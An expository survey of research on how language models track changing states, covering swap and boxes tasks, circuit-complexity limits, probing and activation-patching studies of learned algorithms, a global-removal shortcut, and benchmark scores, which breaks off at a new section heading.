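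Other tests rearrange the whole set at each step. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements. If a program picks every reordering at random, a reader who knows every step except one has only a 1 in 120 chance of guessing the final arrangement, because each possible missing step leads to a different one.

Short stories with pairwise swaps contain easy cases. If each swap picks two of five boxes at random, the chance that a given box holds its original object after k swaps is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ. Copying the opening description is therefore right 60% of the time after one swap, 30% after three, and about 20% after ten, the same as guessing.

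*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes two rules that exclude some of these cases in Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Every person takes part in at least one swap, and the same two people never swap twice in a row, because the second swap would undo the first.

### A boxes task with unnamed contents

The harder boxes task by Fagnou and colleagues, in which moves are described without naming the objects, partly resembles a swap task. Only half of the boxes hold anything, so each object moves more often. Stories have between 1 and 31 operations.

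Moves like these can imitate a swap. If Box 7 is empty, three moves exchange the contents of Boxes 1 and 2: from Box 1 to Box 7, from Box 2 to Box 1, and then from Box 7 to Box 2. But the task also allows moves that lose information, because once two sets of objects are in the same box, they stay together.

Small transformers trained on this task needed several layers to do well. They got 58.8% of stories completely right with two layers, 84.8% with three, and 94.3% with four. Fagnou and colleagues then changed the attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets one position in the text use information from another. If the matrix A records which positions refer directly to which, A² records links of two steps, A³ links of three, and so on. Their layer adds these matrices together, giving less weight to longer links, so it can follow a whole chain at once. A two-layer network with this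 change got 99.1% right, which suggests that the standard networks' main difficulty was the length of the chains.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

A transformer has the same number of layers whether a story has ten swaps or a thousand. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why this might be a fundamental limit. Their argument uses two classes of problems from the theory of circuits:

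- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow moderately with the input, and a gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are on.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains harder problems as well, but nobody has proved it.

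The argument has three steps:

1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that working out the result of a series of reorderings of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹.
2. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that anything a transformer of fixed depth computes in one pass is in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.
3. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can track five objects through reorderings for every possible length.

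The same limit applies to other problems that contain this one, such as following people as they trade coins, or following a chess game from only the starting and target squares of each move. Merrill and colleagues proved that it also holds for common state-space models, an alternative to transformers that keeps a running state as it processes text and had seemed better suited to tracking changes. In their experiments, a simple one-layer recurrent network, which updates its state at every step, learned to combine reorderings. Transformers and state-space models did not learn this with a fixed number of layers.

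The argument requires at least five objects. A fixed-depth circuit can track three objects by keeping two running counts, swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3, and four objects also have a fixed-depth solution. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the many swap tests with three or four objects. It also doesn't explain a failure at any particular length, as Lee (2026) points out in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. A network can be deep enough for a hundred steps without being deep enough for every length.

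In November 2026, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, located the limit more exactly. They divide tracking problems into four levels, which correspond to ways of assigning a value to a variable in a program:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, and x never changes |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 |
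| Change by self-reference | x = x + 5 |
| Swap | x, y = y, x |

The basic boxes task is at the "overwrite" level, which is why the last-mention rule works there.

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that an idealised transformer can solve every problem in the first three levels, at any length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it can't solve any problem beyond those levels. With more limited numerical precision, standard transformers can't even solve every overwriting problem. Some recurrent designs can in principle handle all four levels.

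A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes starts another pass through its layers, and that pass can use what is already written. Lee cites a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a model can track five objects if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, again under standard assumptions.

### Two algorithms that trained networks learn

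These proofs concern what a network could compute, and a trained network may do something else. Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas, who worked together on the 2021 probing study, examined what trained networks do with Zifan Carl Guo in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They generated a million sequences of 100 reorderings for three objects and another million for five. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the arrangement after every step. The input contained only codes for reorderings, with no English sentences.

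They considered four algorithms that the network might learn:

- **Sequential.** Each layer applies one more step, so 100 steps need about 100 layers.
- **Parallel.** A fixed number of layers computes the result for any length. This is possible for three objects but not for five, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.
- **Associative.** The network combines neighbouring steps into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. Since 2⁷ = 128, seven rounds are enough for 100 steps.
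- **Parity-associative.** The network first works out one easy fact about the answer, its parity, and then computes the rest by the associative method.

The associative method works because (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) gives the same result as applying the four reorderings one by one. In the boxes example, a network could combine "swap 1 and 2" with "swap 3 and 4" into one reordering before using the contents of the boxes.

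Parity is whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of pairwise swaps. To find the parity of a whole sequence, a network only has to check whether the number of odd steps is even or odd, regardless of their order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects, so this shortcut alone only raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

#### Telling the algorithms apart

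Each algorithm should leave a different pattern in the activations. Li and colleagues trained two probes on each layer, one to predict the arrangement and the other to predict its parity.

They also used a form of activation patching. They changed the first step of a sequence so that the final answer was different, and ran the network on the changed version. Then, in one layer at a time, they restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. If the original answer came back, the restored activations contained information that the answer still depended on.

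| Algorithm | Probe for the arrangement | Stretch to restore in patching |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Improves by the same amount with each layer | Grows by one step per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Short until that layer; restoring earlier positions has no effect afterwards |
| Associative | Covers about twice as many steps with each layer | Roughly doubles with each layer |
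| Parity-associative | Like associative, but a parity probe is perfect much earlier | A mixture of the parallel and associative patterns |

If a network uses the parity-associative algorithm, the patching pattern should depend on whether the answers to the original and changed sequences have the same parity. If they do, the pattern should look associative. If they don't, it should look largely parallel, because the network computes parity in its early layers.

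The networks that learned the task matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and probing and patching always identified the same one. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm, even with three objects. The same model could learn either mechanism depending only on the order of its training examples.

Attention patterns supported the distinction. Some early parts of the parity-associative networks attended almost exclusively to odd steps, but the associative networks had no such parts. Li and colleagues caution that a network using a given algorithm must show the matching pattern, but showing the pattern doesn't prove that the network uses exactly that algorithm.

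Both kinds of network combine the effects of a block of steps in their middle layers, rather than updating the arrangement one step at a time. A probe for the current arrangement may therefore fail in those layers even when the final answer will be right.

#### Steering the choice

Pretrained Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm, while those starting from random weights mostly learned the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Model size had little effect.

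Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by adding an extra stage of training, which they tested on three objects. Networks that first learned to predict only parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. To steer networks toward the associative algorithm, they first trained them on artificial documents in which some reorderings tended to appear together. Networks that started from random weights then always learned it. Training on completely random documents had no such effect, and neither did starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them.

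The algorithm a network uses affects its accuracy on long sequences. Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually near that of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped sharply. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative networks, the arrangement became wrong before the parity did. In one experiment, networks were trained on 25 steps and tested on 50, and the associative ones succeeded while the parity-associative ones failed.

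Transformers don't always learn either mechanism well. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, and the transformers never fully learned the swap problems, even at the lengths used in training. Li and colleagues may have had better results because they gave their networks the right arrangement after every step, which is much more informative than a final answer alone.

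### Three small worlds and a baseline that ignores every update

To test general-purpose models in plain English, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, built three tasks:

- In **LinearWorld**, three people stand in a line and swap positions. The question is whether one person is now to the left or right of another.
- In **HandSwap**, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap what they hold. The question is what one of them is holding.
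- In **Lights**, five switches control the lights in three rooms. The question is whether one of the lights is on.

For each task they simulated 50 stories with ten updates and asked a question after every update. They compared the models with a "stateless" baseline that ignores all updates, in other words the copy-the-start rule. The table gives part of the results for HandSwap, where "reasoning" means that the prompt asked for written reasoning:

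| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignoring all updates | 100% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 34% |

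Every model scored perfectly before the first swap, so the models understood the question. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B could follow one swap, but after five it did no better than the baseline. Written reasoning helped Llama 3 70B a great deal but made little difference to GPT-3.5, which apparently couldn't keep its written steps correct for long.

LinearWorld gave similar results. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B answered correctly 52% of the time without written reasoning, which matched the baseline, and 84% of the time with it.

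GPT-4o probably wrote out some reasoning even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Rezaee and colleagues found that its answers grew longer as the number of updates increased, with a correlation of 0.85 when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning and 0.91 when it did. That GPT-4o did well without being asked to reason is therefore poor evidence that it could track the swaps internally.

Lights is a weaker test than the other two. In Rezaee and colleagues' example configuration, a switch turns a light on or off regardless of its current state, so only the last press that affects the room matters. Four of the five switches affect any given room. If each switch is equally likely to be pressed, the last press alone is enough to answer 80% of the questions.

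LinearWorld also contained easy cases. Scores didn't fall when Rezaee and colleagues increased the number of people from three to five, although they had expected a drop. With more people, a question was more likely to involve two whose relative order hadn't changed. A version that asked only about pairs whose order had changed was harder, especially for models that did well on short stories and badly on long ones.

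Models also did better when people moved by a stated distance, such as five units to the left, instead of swapping. They often added up one person's movements separately from everyone else's. This works because the order of additions doesn't matter, but it doesn't work for swaps.

Although the paper came out in November 2025, all the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Newer models without written reasoning

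Later studies were stricter about preventing models from writing out steps, and scores fell quickly. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on tracking four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps. In one condition, models could write only the final arrangement. With 24 possible arrangements, a random guess is right 4.2% of the time.

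With two swaps, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, gave the right arrangement in 58% of cases. With four or more swaps, the 12 models that could do the task reliably when writing out the steps averaged 4.1% correct without doing so, no better than guessing.

This probably happens because ordinary training doesn't teach these models to combine swaps internally, even though their architecture allows it. The complexity argument can't explain it, because the task has only four objects and four steps need only two rounds of the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues' much smaller network could follow about 100 steps in one pass after training on the task.

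Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked Google's Gemma 4 26B several questions about each story. With four objects and immediate answers, it scored as follows:

| Swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of an object the last swap moved | 100% | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| Location of an object no swap touched | 100% | 98% | 31% | 17% |
| What the last swap said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

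This is almost the reverse of the early results on the boxes task, where weak models were right about untouched boxes and wrong about the rest. Gemma could still report the last swap perfectly, and it could usually answer when the prompt supplied the current state, so it could handle both the sentence describing a swap and the question. Copying the opening description would have given the right location for every untouched object, so the model must have been using some other method that didn't work.

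Lee found a failure after even fewer steps, using random reorderings of five items. Without visible reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right result for only 3 of 100 two-step sequences. It typically gave the latest reordering as its answer, which is right after one step but almost never after two. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it got 96 of 100 right.

### What written reasoning adds

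In Xin's test, writing out the steps made the larger models nearly perfect. After 24 swaps, Qwen3-14B gave the correct final arrangement in 99.7% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 98.3%. Both models wrote the full arrangement after each swap, so they only had to apply one swap at a time to an arrangement they had just written.

Xin also checked whether the answers depended on those steps by replacing one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and letting the model continue. Qwen3-14B's later steps and final answer followed the altered arrangement in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of the model. The smallest Qwen3 models did so in 16% to 18% of cases, mostly because they couldn't track the swaps reliably in the first place. This test, which changes text instead of activations, is good evidence that the larger models store the state in their written steps in this task.

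Dai and Fan tested models with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on let the models follow longer stories in 12 of 13 cases, with a median increase in length of 4.6 times.

The best current models can continue for much longer. In November 2026, Lee gave ten of them documents in which five people swap rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times, and told them not to run code. There were five documents of each length, and a model had to place all five people correctly. With 1,000 swaps, the results were:

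| Model | Documents right, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0 |

Five documents are too few to rank models with similar scores. One document happens to end with everyone back in their original room, so a model that simply copies the starting positions gets one out of five. But copying can't produce a score of four or five, and tracking five people through 1,000 swaps is far more demanding than anything in the earlier tests.

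The models used long reasoning to do this. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. This growth is roughly proportional to the number of swaps, as one would expect if the model worked through them in order.

The models that failed could generally read the swaps. Lee also had seven models list the swaps in chunks of 50 lines, while an ordinary program applied them. All seven then solved all five of the longest documents, though four of them had solved none alone. Most of these four therefore had trouble combining the swaps. Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, had reached its output limit before giving an answer.

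#### Where current models still fail

StateBench, the benchmark Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal built from their four levels, is harder. It has up to 64,000 assignments and contains matched versions of each problem. For example, the generator turns a swap problem into an overwriting problem by replacing each swap with direct statements of the values it would have produced. The number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same, so a difference in scores should come mainly from the kind of update.

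Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the set-once and overwriting versions, but on self-referential updates and swaps their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A test with only overwriting would not have revealed this weakness.

Some of these failures were due to limits on output length. Lee repeated part of the test with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On swap problems of about 32,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 got only 4 of 30 right, but it hit the limit on 24 of them. The limit doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's failures. It got none right, although it hit the limit on only 4 problems, and it got one right with a limit four times as high and a higher reasoning setting.

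When the models could write and run a program instead, Opus 5.5 solved all 30 of these problems and GPT-6 Sol solved 27.

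## Inside the models, 2026: answers assembled at the question, and a removal shortcut

Test scores alone don't show how a model reaches its answers, so in 2026 two research groups examined the internal workings of models answering questions about boxes whose contents had changed. Both concluded that the models do most of the computation only when they reach the question. One group also found that when a sentence describes removing an object from one box, a model may treat the object as gone from every box.

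### Looking up a box that nothing has changed

Both groups built on a 2024 study in which Prakash and colleagues looked for a circuit in Llama 7B, meaning a small set of components that can do the task without the rest of the model. The task had seven boxes and no operations. The components were attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, and each copies information from some positions in the text to others.

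To find the important heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal from a story that had different boxes and objects. If the right answer then became much less likely, they kept the connection. This procedure, followed by some pruning, left 72 heads in four groups. Suppose the text begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the". The circuit then works in four steps:

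1. At the "F" in the description, heads in early layers gather information about the clause they are in.
2. At the "F" in the question, other heads look back to the earlier "F" and pick up the position of the object next to it.
3. At the final "the", a third group of heads collects this position.
4. Heads in later layers use the position to look directly at "apple" and copy it into the answer.

The circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model, when the output of every head outside it was replaced by that head's average. Random sets with the same number of heads scored zero.

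In steps 2 and 3, the heads mainly pass along a position in the list, such as "third object". Prakash and colleagues checked this by copying activations from a story with a question about its third box into a story with different names and a question about its first box. The model then tended to name the third object in the second story.

Models can find an item by its position in a list, but this becomes less reliable as the list grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models and found that the position signal is noisy for items in the middle. The models compensate by also looking up an item through the name it is paired with and by using a direct pointer to the item.

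None of this involves updating. If the apple moved to Box Q, a lookup in the description would give the wrong answer.

### When the contents become readable

Tang and colleagues reintroduced the operations, using stories that contained Put, Remove and Move and ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the". They mostly studied CodeLlama 13B and checked some of the results on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

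They first asked whether a model keeps an up-to-date record of all seven boxes as the story goes on. To find out, they trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the", with one probe for each of the 100 possible objects:

- The whole-world probes predicted which box the object was in, or that it was in none.
- The queried-box probes predicted whether the object was in the box the question asked about.
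- The mention probes predicted whether the story had mentioned the object at all.

Tang and colleagues counted only objects mentioned in the story. The queried-box probes were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The whole-world probes stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The mention probes did well, so the activations contain some information about the whole story, but it isn't organized by box. Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result.

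The whole-world score may be even less impressive than it looks. Suppose the probes can recover only the contents of the queried box from the activations, and guess at random among eight options for every other object. Since the queried box holds about a seventh of the objects, they would score about 25% (1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8).

Most of the objects in a story are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "absent" would also score well, which makes the 90% hard to interpret on its own. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues report more informative figures for CodeLlama. The queried-box probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they marked as present were actually there (precision). The box's contents can therefore be read at the end of the question, but far from perfectly.

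The boxes' contents are much harder to read earlier in the story. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the box numbers inside the operations, to predict what each box held at that moment. Accuracy was 88%, almost the same as before, but recall fell to 29% and precision to 13%. For Llama 3.1 70B, recall was 51% and precision was 15%. They conclude that the models don't update the boxes as the story unfolds, and collect the relevant facts only once the question names a box.

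In stories that the models answered correctly, Tang and colleagues did not find the models working through the operations in order, one layer at a time, after that point. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, gains a watch, then loses the peach. If the layers followed this sequence, the peach alone should be easiest to read in early layers and the watch alone in later ones. Instead, probes for earlier contents did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents, and were less accurate. Probes for earlier contents would have some success even without such a sequence, because the earlier and final contents overlap.

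The networks that Li and colleagues trained on reorderings in 2025 did combine steps from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the results differ because every operation in the boxes task names the objects, which is also why the last-mention rule works there.

These findings come from models that were often wrong. Tang and colleagues ran the probing experiments without examples in the prompt. In that setting, CodeLlama gave a box's exact contents in only 5% of cases after one operation on it, or 13% excluding empty boxes. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 29% of cases, but adding an instruction and two examples raised this to 91%. The whole-world probes might have found more if the model had answered most questions correctly.

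### Adding an object

CodeLlama processes "Put the watch into Box 1" much like "The watch is in Box 1", a sentence with a similar effect. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects added by a "Put" sentence. Both circuits have the four groups of attention heads that Prakash and colleagues described.

The two circuits share many of their heads at the final "the". They mostly use different heads at the box numbers, but the heads that first link an object to its box do the same job in both. When Tang and colleagues swapped these heads between the circuits, performance held up better than when they swapped any other group. Both circuits also store the object's position in the list in the same part of the activations.

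To answer a question about a box that held a peach and then received a watch, the model has to retrieve objects from two places. The first object CodeLlama named was right in 91% of such stories, but its full answer was right in only 19%, because it usually listed only the original contents or only the new ones.

### Removing an object from every box

Removal is harder to study because the model has to keep an object out of the answer even though the text names it twice. Tang and colleagues first looked at the scores that the model converts into next-word probabilities, comparing each object's score in stories with and without a Remove sentence.

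Adding a sentence that removed an object raised the scores of most objects in the story. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. This happened even when the question asked about a different box, though the effect was stronger when it asked about the box the object was removed from. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed a similar pattern, including some without special training on code.

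They then looked for a record of the removal in the activations. Their probes assigned one of three labels to each object-box pair: never there, there, or removed. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read the correct label at both "jar" and "2".

To see which mark the model uses, Tang and colleagues erased the directions the probes had used, one layer at a time, and let the model answer. Erasing them at "jar" in the early layers usually brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing them at "2" didn't. They conclude that the model relies on a mark that means "the jar is gone" and doesn't refer to a box.

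Word order may be part of the reason. These models process text from left to right, so at "jar" the activations can reflect the word "Remove" but not the box number that follows. Testing the wording "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether the model can attach the box number to the mark when the number comes before "jar".

Move combines the two mechanisms by putting a removal mark on the object and linking it to its new box. The link must be able to outweigh the mark, or the model would treat moved objects as being in no box.

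The original boxes data can't reveal this flaw, because each object exists only once. If a Remove sentence takes the jar out of Box 2, the jar is in no box, so "the jar is gone everywhere" is true. The data also contain no impossible removals, and removed objects never return.

### Three tests that expose global removal

Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of story in which removing an object everywhere gives the wrong answer. These are short examples of each:

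| Test | Story | Right answer | Answer if removal is global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it isn't in | The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 0. Box 1 contains the | cup | nothing |
| Same object in two boxes | The key is in Box 0, the coin and the key are in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 0. Box 1 contains the | coin and key | coin |
| Putting a removed object back | The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1. Put the cup into Box 0. Box 0 contains the | key and cup | key |

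The experiment used 300 stories of each kind. In the results below, recall and precision refer to the objects the model listed in its answer. "Wrongful removal" is how often the model left out the object as if it were gone. "Repaired" is the share of those failures in which erasing the removal mark in the single layer where this worked best restored the object to the answer.

| Test | Model | Recall | Precision | Wrongful removal | Repaired |
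|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not in the box | CodeLlama 13B | 50% | 61% | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama 13B | 69% | 85% | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 85% | 27% | 74% |
| Removed object put back | CodeLlama 13B | 61% | 85% | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 97% | 1% | 50% |

The larger model failed the third test on only about three stories (1%), so its 50% repair rate is based on too few cases to mean much.

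The last-mention rule would produce a similar pattern. It fails the first two tests, because the last sentence about the object removes it, and passes the third, because the last sentence puts the object back. Llama 3.1 70B fails the first two only some of the time, so it can't be following the rule strictly. CodeLlama does worse than the rule on the third test, where it often ignores that the Put came after the Remove. Erasing the mark seldom helped on that test, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the model also has to put the two operations in the right order.

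In the first test, "Remove the cup from Box 0" makes no sense when the cup is in Box 1, so a cooperative reader might assume a mistake and take the cup out of Box 1. Putting the same object in two boxes makes the test fairer, because the instruction is then possible and clear. The failure rates on this second test are lower, at 56% and 27%, but still high for such short stories.

CodeLlama also leaves objects out for other reasons, as the Put results showed, so some of its failures may have nothing to do with removal. But in the test with the same object in two boxes, erasing the mark brought the object back in nearly three-quarters of the failures for both models, which suggests that the mark caused most of them.

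CodeLlama dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The tests are easy to add to any version of the boxes task.

### Swaps applied when the question arrives

In June 2026, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, asked the same question about swaps. They used four instruction-tuned models and short stories like this one:

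> Box R contains the key. Box S contains the cup. Box T contains the coin. Swap the items of Box R and Box S. Which item does Box R contain?

A model could rewrite its record right after the swap, so that Box R is now linked to the cup and Box S to the key. Or it could keep the original links and apply the swap only when a question arrives. Asked about Box R, it would then redirect the question to Box S and give the object that Box S held at the start. If the swap exchanges boxes i and j, define

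- ρ(i) = j,
- ρ(j) = i,
- ρ(k) = k for every other box k.

The answer about box k is then s₀(ρ(k)), where s₀ is the opening state. Nothing in s₀ has to change.

Oh and Demberg's results favour this second account. They copied activations between stories that differed in one detail, to trace where each piece of information travels. In later layers, information about the cup went straight from its original mention to the answer. It didn't pass through the box labels, where one would expect to find it if the model had linked the cup to Box R after the swap. Information about the two boxes travelled through the swap sentence and the question.

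They then looked for the heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object in 89% of stories, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. The circuits in the other models were similarly small:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Circuit | Full model | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
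| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 89% | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 91% | 100% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 84% | 99% | 38% |

One group of attention heads in Gemma 2 9B seems to hold the redirected address. Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention pattern with the pattern from a story whose answer was in a different place. The score of the object at that place in the original story rose by 6.79. When the other story had different objects but its answer was in the same place, the score of that story's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry a location rather than an object's name.

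The details vary by model family. In the Gemma models, the question and the description both carry a label for the box's place in the list, and the heads match the two. The Llama models depend more on the labels in the description.

When only one swap matters, though, the model needs to redirect the question only once. A shortcut that applies just the last swap naming the box would also get every one of these stories right. Oh and Demberg traced the same flow of information in stories with five boxes and a second, distracting swap, but they didn't test a chain in which one swap changes the effect of another. For such a chain, the model would have to combine several redirections in the right order. Models without written reasoning may have trouble with this step, as they did in Xin's tests.

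### What a failed search can show

The claim that models don't update their records depends largely on negative results, and a probe can only find information at the positions and layers researchers test.

Tang and colleagues tried the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, and "the" worked best. But for the box numbers earlier in the story, they trained the probes for a box's contents only on the last layer. The removal mark was clearest around layers 5 to 10, and the last layer is closest to predicting the next word. The middle layers could therefore hold a record of each box that these probes missed. Another experiment tested whether the marks for earlier operations build up from sentence to sentence, and the probes did barely better than chance, which makes such a record less likely.

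The model could also store each object's location at that object's latest mention, spreading the record across the text. A probe that tries to read the whole world state from a single word would miss this record, but the model could still retrieve it from the earlier words. This would resemble Heim's file cards more than a single table of boxes.

Oh and Demberg's main comparison has a similar limit. They replaced the activations at the full stop after the swap and, separately, at the colon just before the answer. Replacing them at the full stop mainly affected questions about one box, while replacing them at the colon had a stronger effect for all three. But the model computes its answer from the activations at the colon, so either account predicts a strong effect there. The weak effect at the full stop is better evidence against a complete update, but it covers only one position.

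#### When erasing a mark does nothing

Tang and colleagues also infer that the model doesn't use the removal mark at the box number, because erasing the mark changed nothing. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, November 2026) gives a reason to be careful about this kind of inference. It shows that a probe can accurately read a fact from directions in the activations that the model hardly uses.

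The problem arises when nothing in the training of the probe discourages large weights. For a probe that predicts a number, such as a year, the weight on each independent direction is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is how strongly the activations in that direction vary together with the fact, v is how much they vary at all, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is zero. If the activations barely vary in some direction, v is tiny, and even a slight chance correlation gets a large weight. The probe then depends heavily on a direction that may have no effect on the output.

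Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of well-known people. They copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. For the probe trained without a penalty, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a well-chosen penalty, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly for its effect on the output. The probe without a penalty was nevertheless the most accurate on its training data.

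Tang and colleagues trained their probes without a penalty of this kind, so they may have erased the wrong direction at the box number. They also tried erasing the direction in many layers at once and pushing the activations towards the opposite label, but these attempts used directions from the same probes, so they don't rule out that possibility.

The objection probably has only limited force here. Emneby and colleagues tested only one large model, and their probes predict quantities, whereas Tang and colleagues' probes choose between labels. The same kind of probe also worked at the box number for Put, where erasing its directions did remove the added object from the answer. The three new tests measure wrongful removal without any probe. The evidence for global removal is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that the mark at the box number plays no part is weaker. Tang and colleagues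 think a box-specific mechanism probably exists but is usually too weak to prevail.

Replacing the whole activation at a position avoids the problem of choosing a direction. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a small check of this kind in arithmetic. The researchers took the activations from layer 12 onwards, just before a model began its written reasoning, and replaced them with those from another problem. In 40 attempts, the intermediate value the model then wrote never changed. In that set-up the model apparently worked out the value from the text of the problem while writing, much as the models in the boxes task seem to assemble their answers only when they reach the question.

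### Is answering at the question a form of tracking?

Tang and colleagues say the models solve "a fundamentally sequential task using a non-sequential strategy". They regard this as a weakness, and the case for that view is partly practical. A model with an up-to-date record could immediately answer a question about any box. A model that waits for the question has to search the story again each time, then combine everything it finds using only its remaining layers.

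The marks may also fade. As stories got longer, the mark at the box number became steadily harder to read, while the cruder mark at the object's name stayed about equally clear. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps by dividing a long story into short stretches, so the marks don't have to last as long. On this view, a model that gathers scattered marks at the end is using a shortcut, and the three new tests show how that shortcut fails.

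A model that assembles its answer only when the question arrives could still count as tracking state, because Kim and Schuster ask only whether a model can infer the final state, not when it does so. A person with the story in front of them might also wait for the question, then scan the page for sentences about Box 3. Drożdż and Heilbron note that psychologists have found readers often make do with a "good-enough" understanding rather than a full picture of a text.

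In the boxes task, the question comes after the story, so a model can prepare for it only by tracking all seven boxes. Putting the question first would be a fairer test of whether a model can follow one box step by step.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "shortcut". *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses the word to mean replacing many sequential steps with a few layers that work in parallel. Such a shortcut can be exactly right, and the parallel methods that Li and colleagues found in their trained networks are shortcuts in this sense. The shortcuts that entity tracking tests try to rule out are different because they fail on some items.

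It seems best to judge when a model works out its answer separately from the rule it uses. Waiting for the question isn't a flaw in itself, since a program that stored every operation and worked out a box's contents only on request would never make a mistake. Global removal is a flaw whatever the timing, because it ignores which box the sentence says the object leaves. Llama 3.1 70B shows that a model can wait without relying on this rule. Its probe results suggest that it also waits for the question, yet it took account of the order almost every time when an object was removed and later put back.

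## Tracking objects in everyday stories, 2026: smaller models succeed, but on which test?

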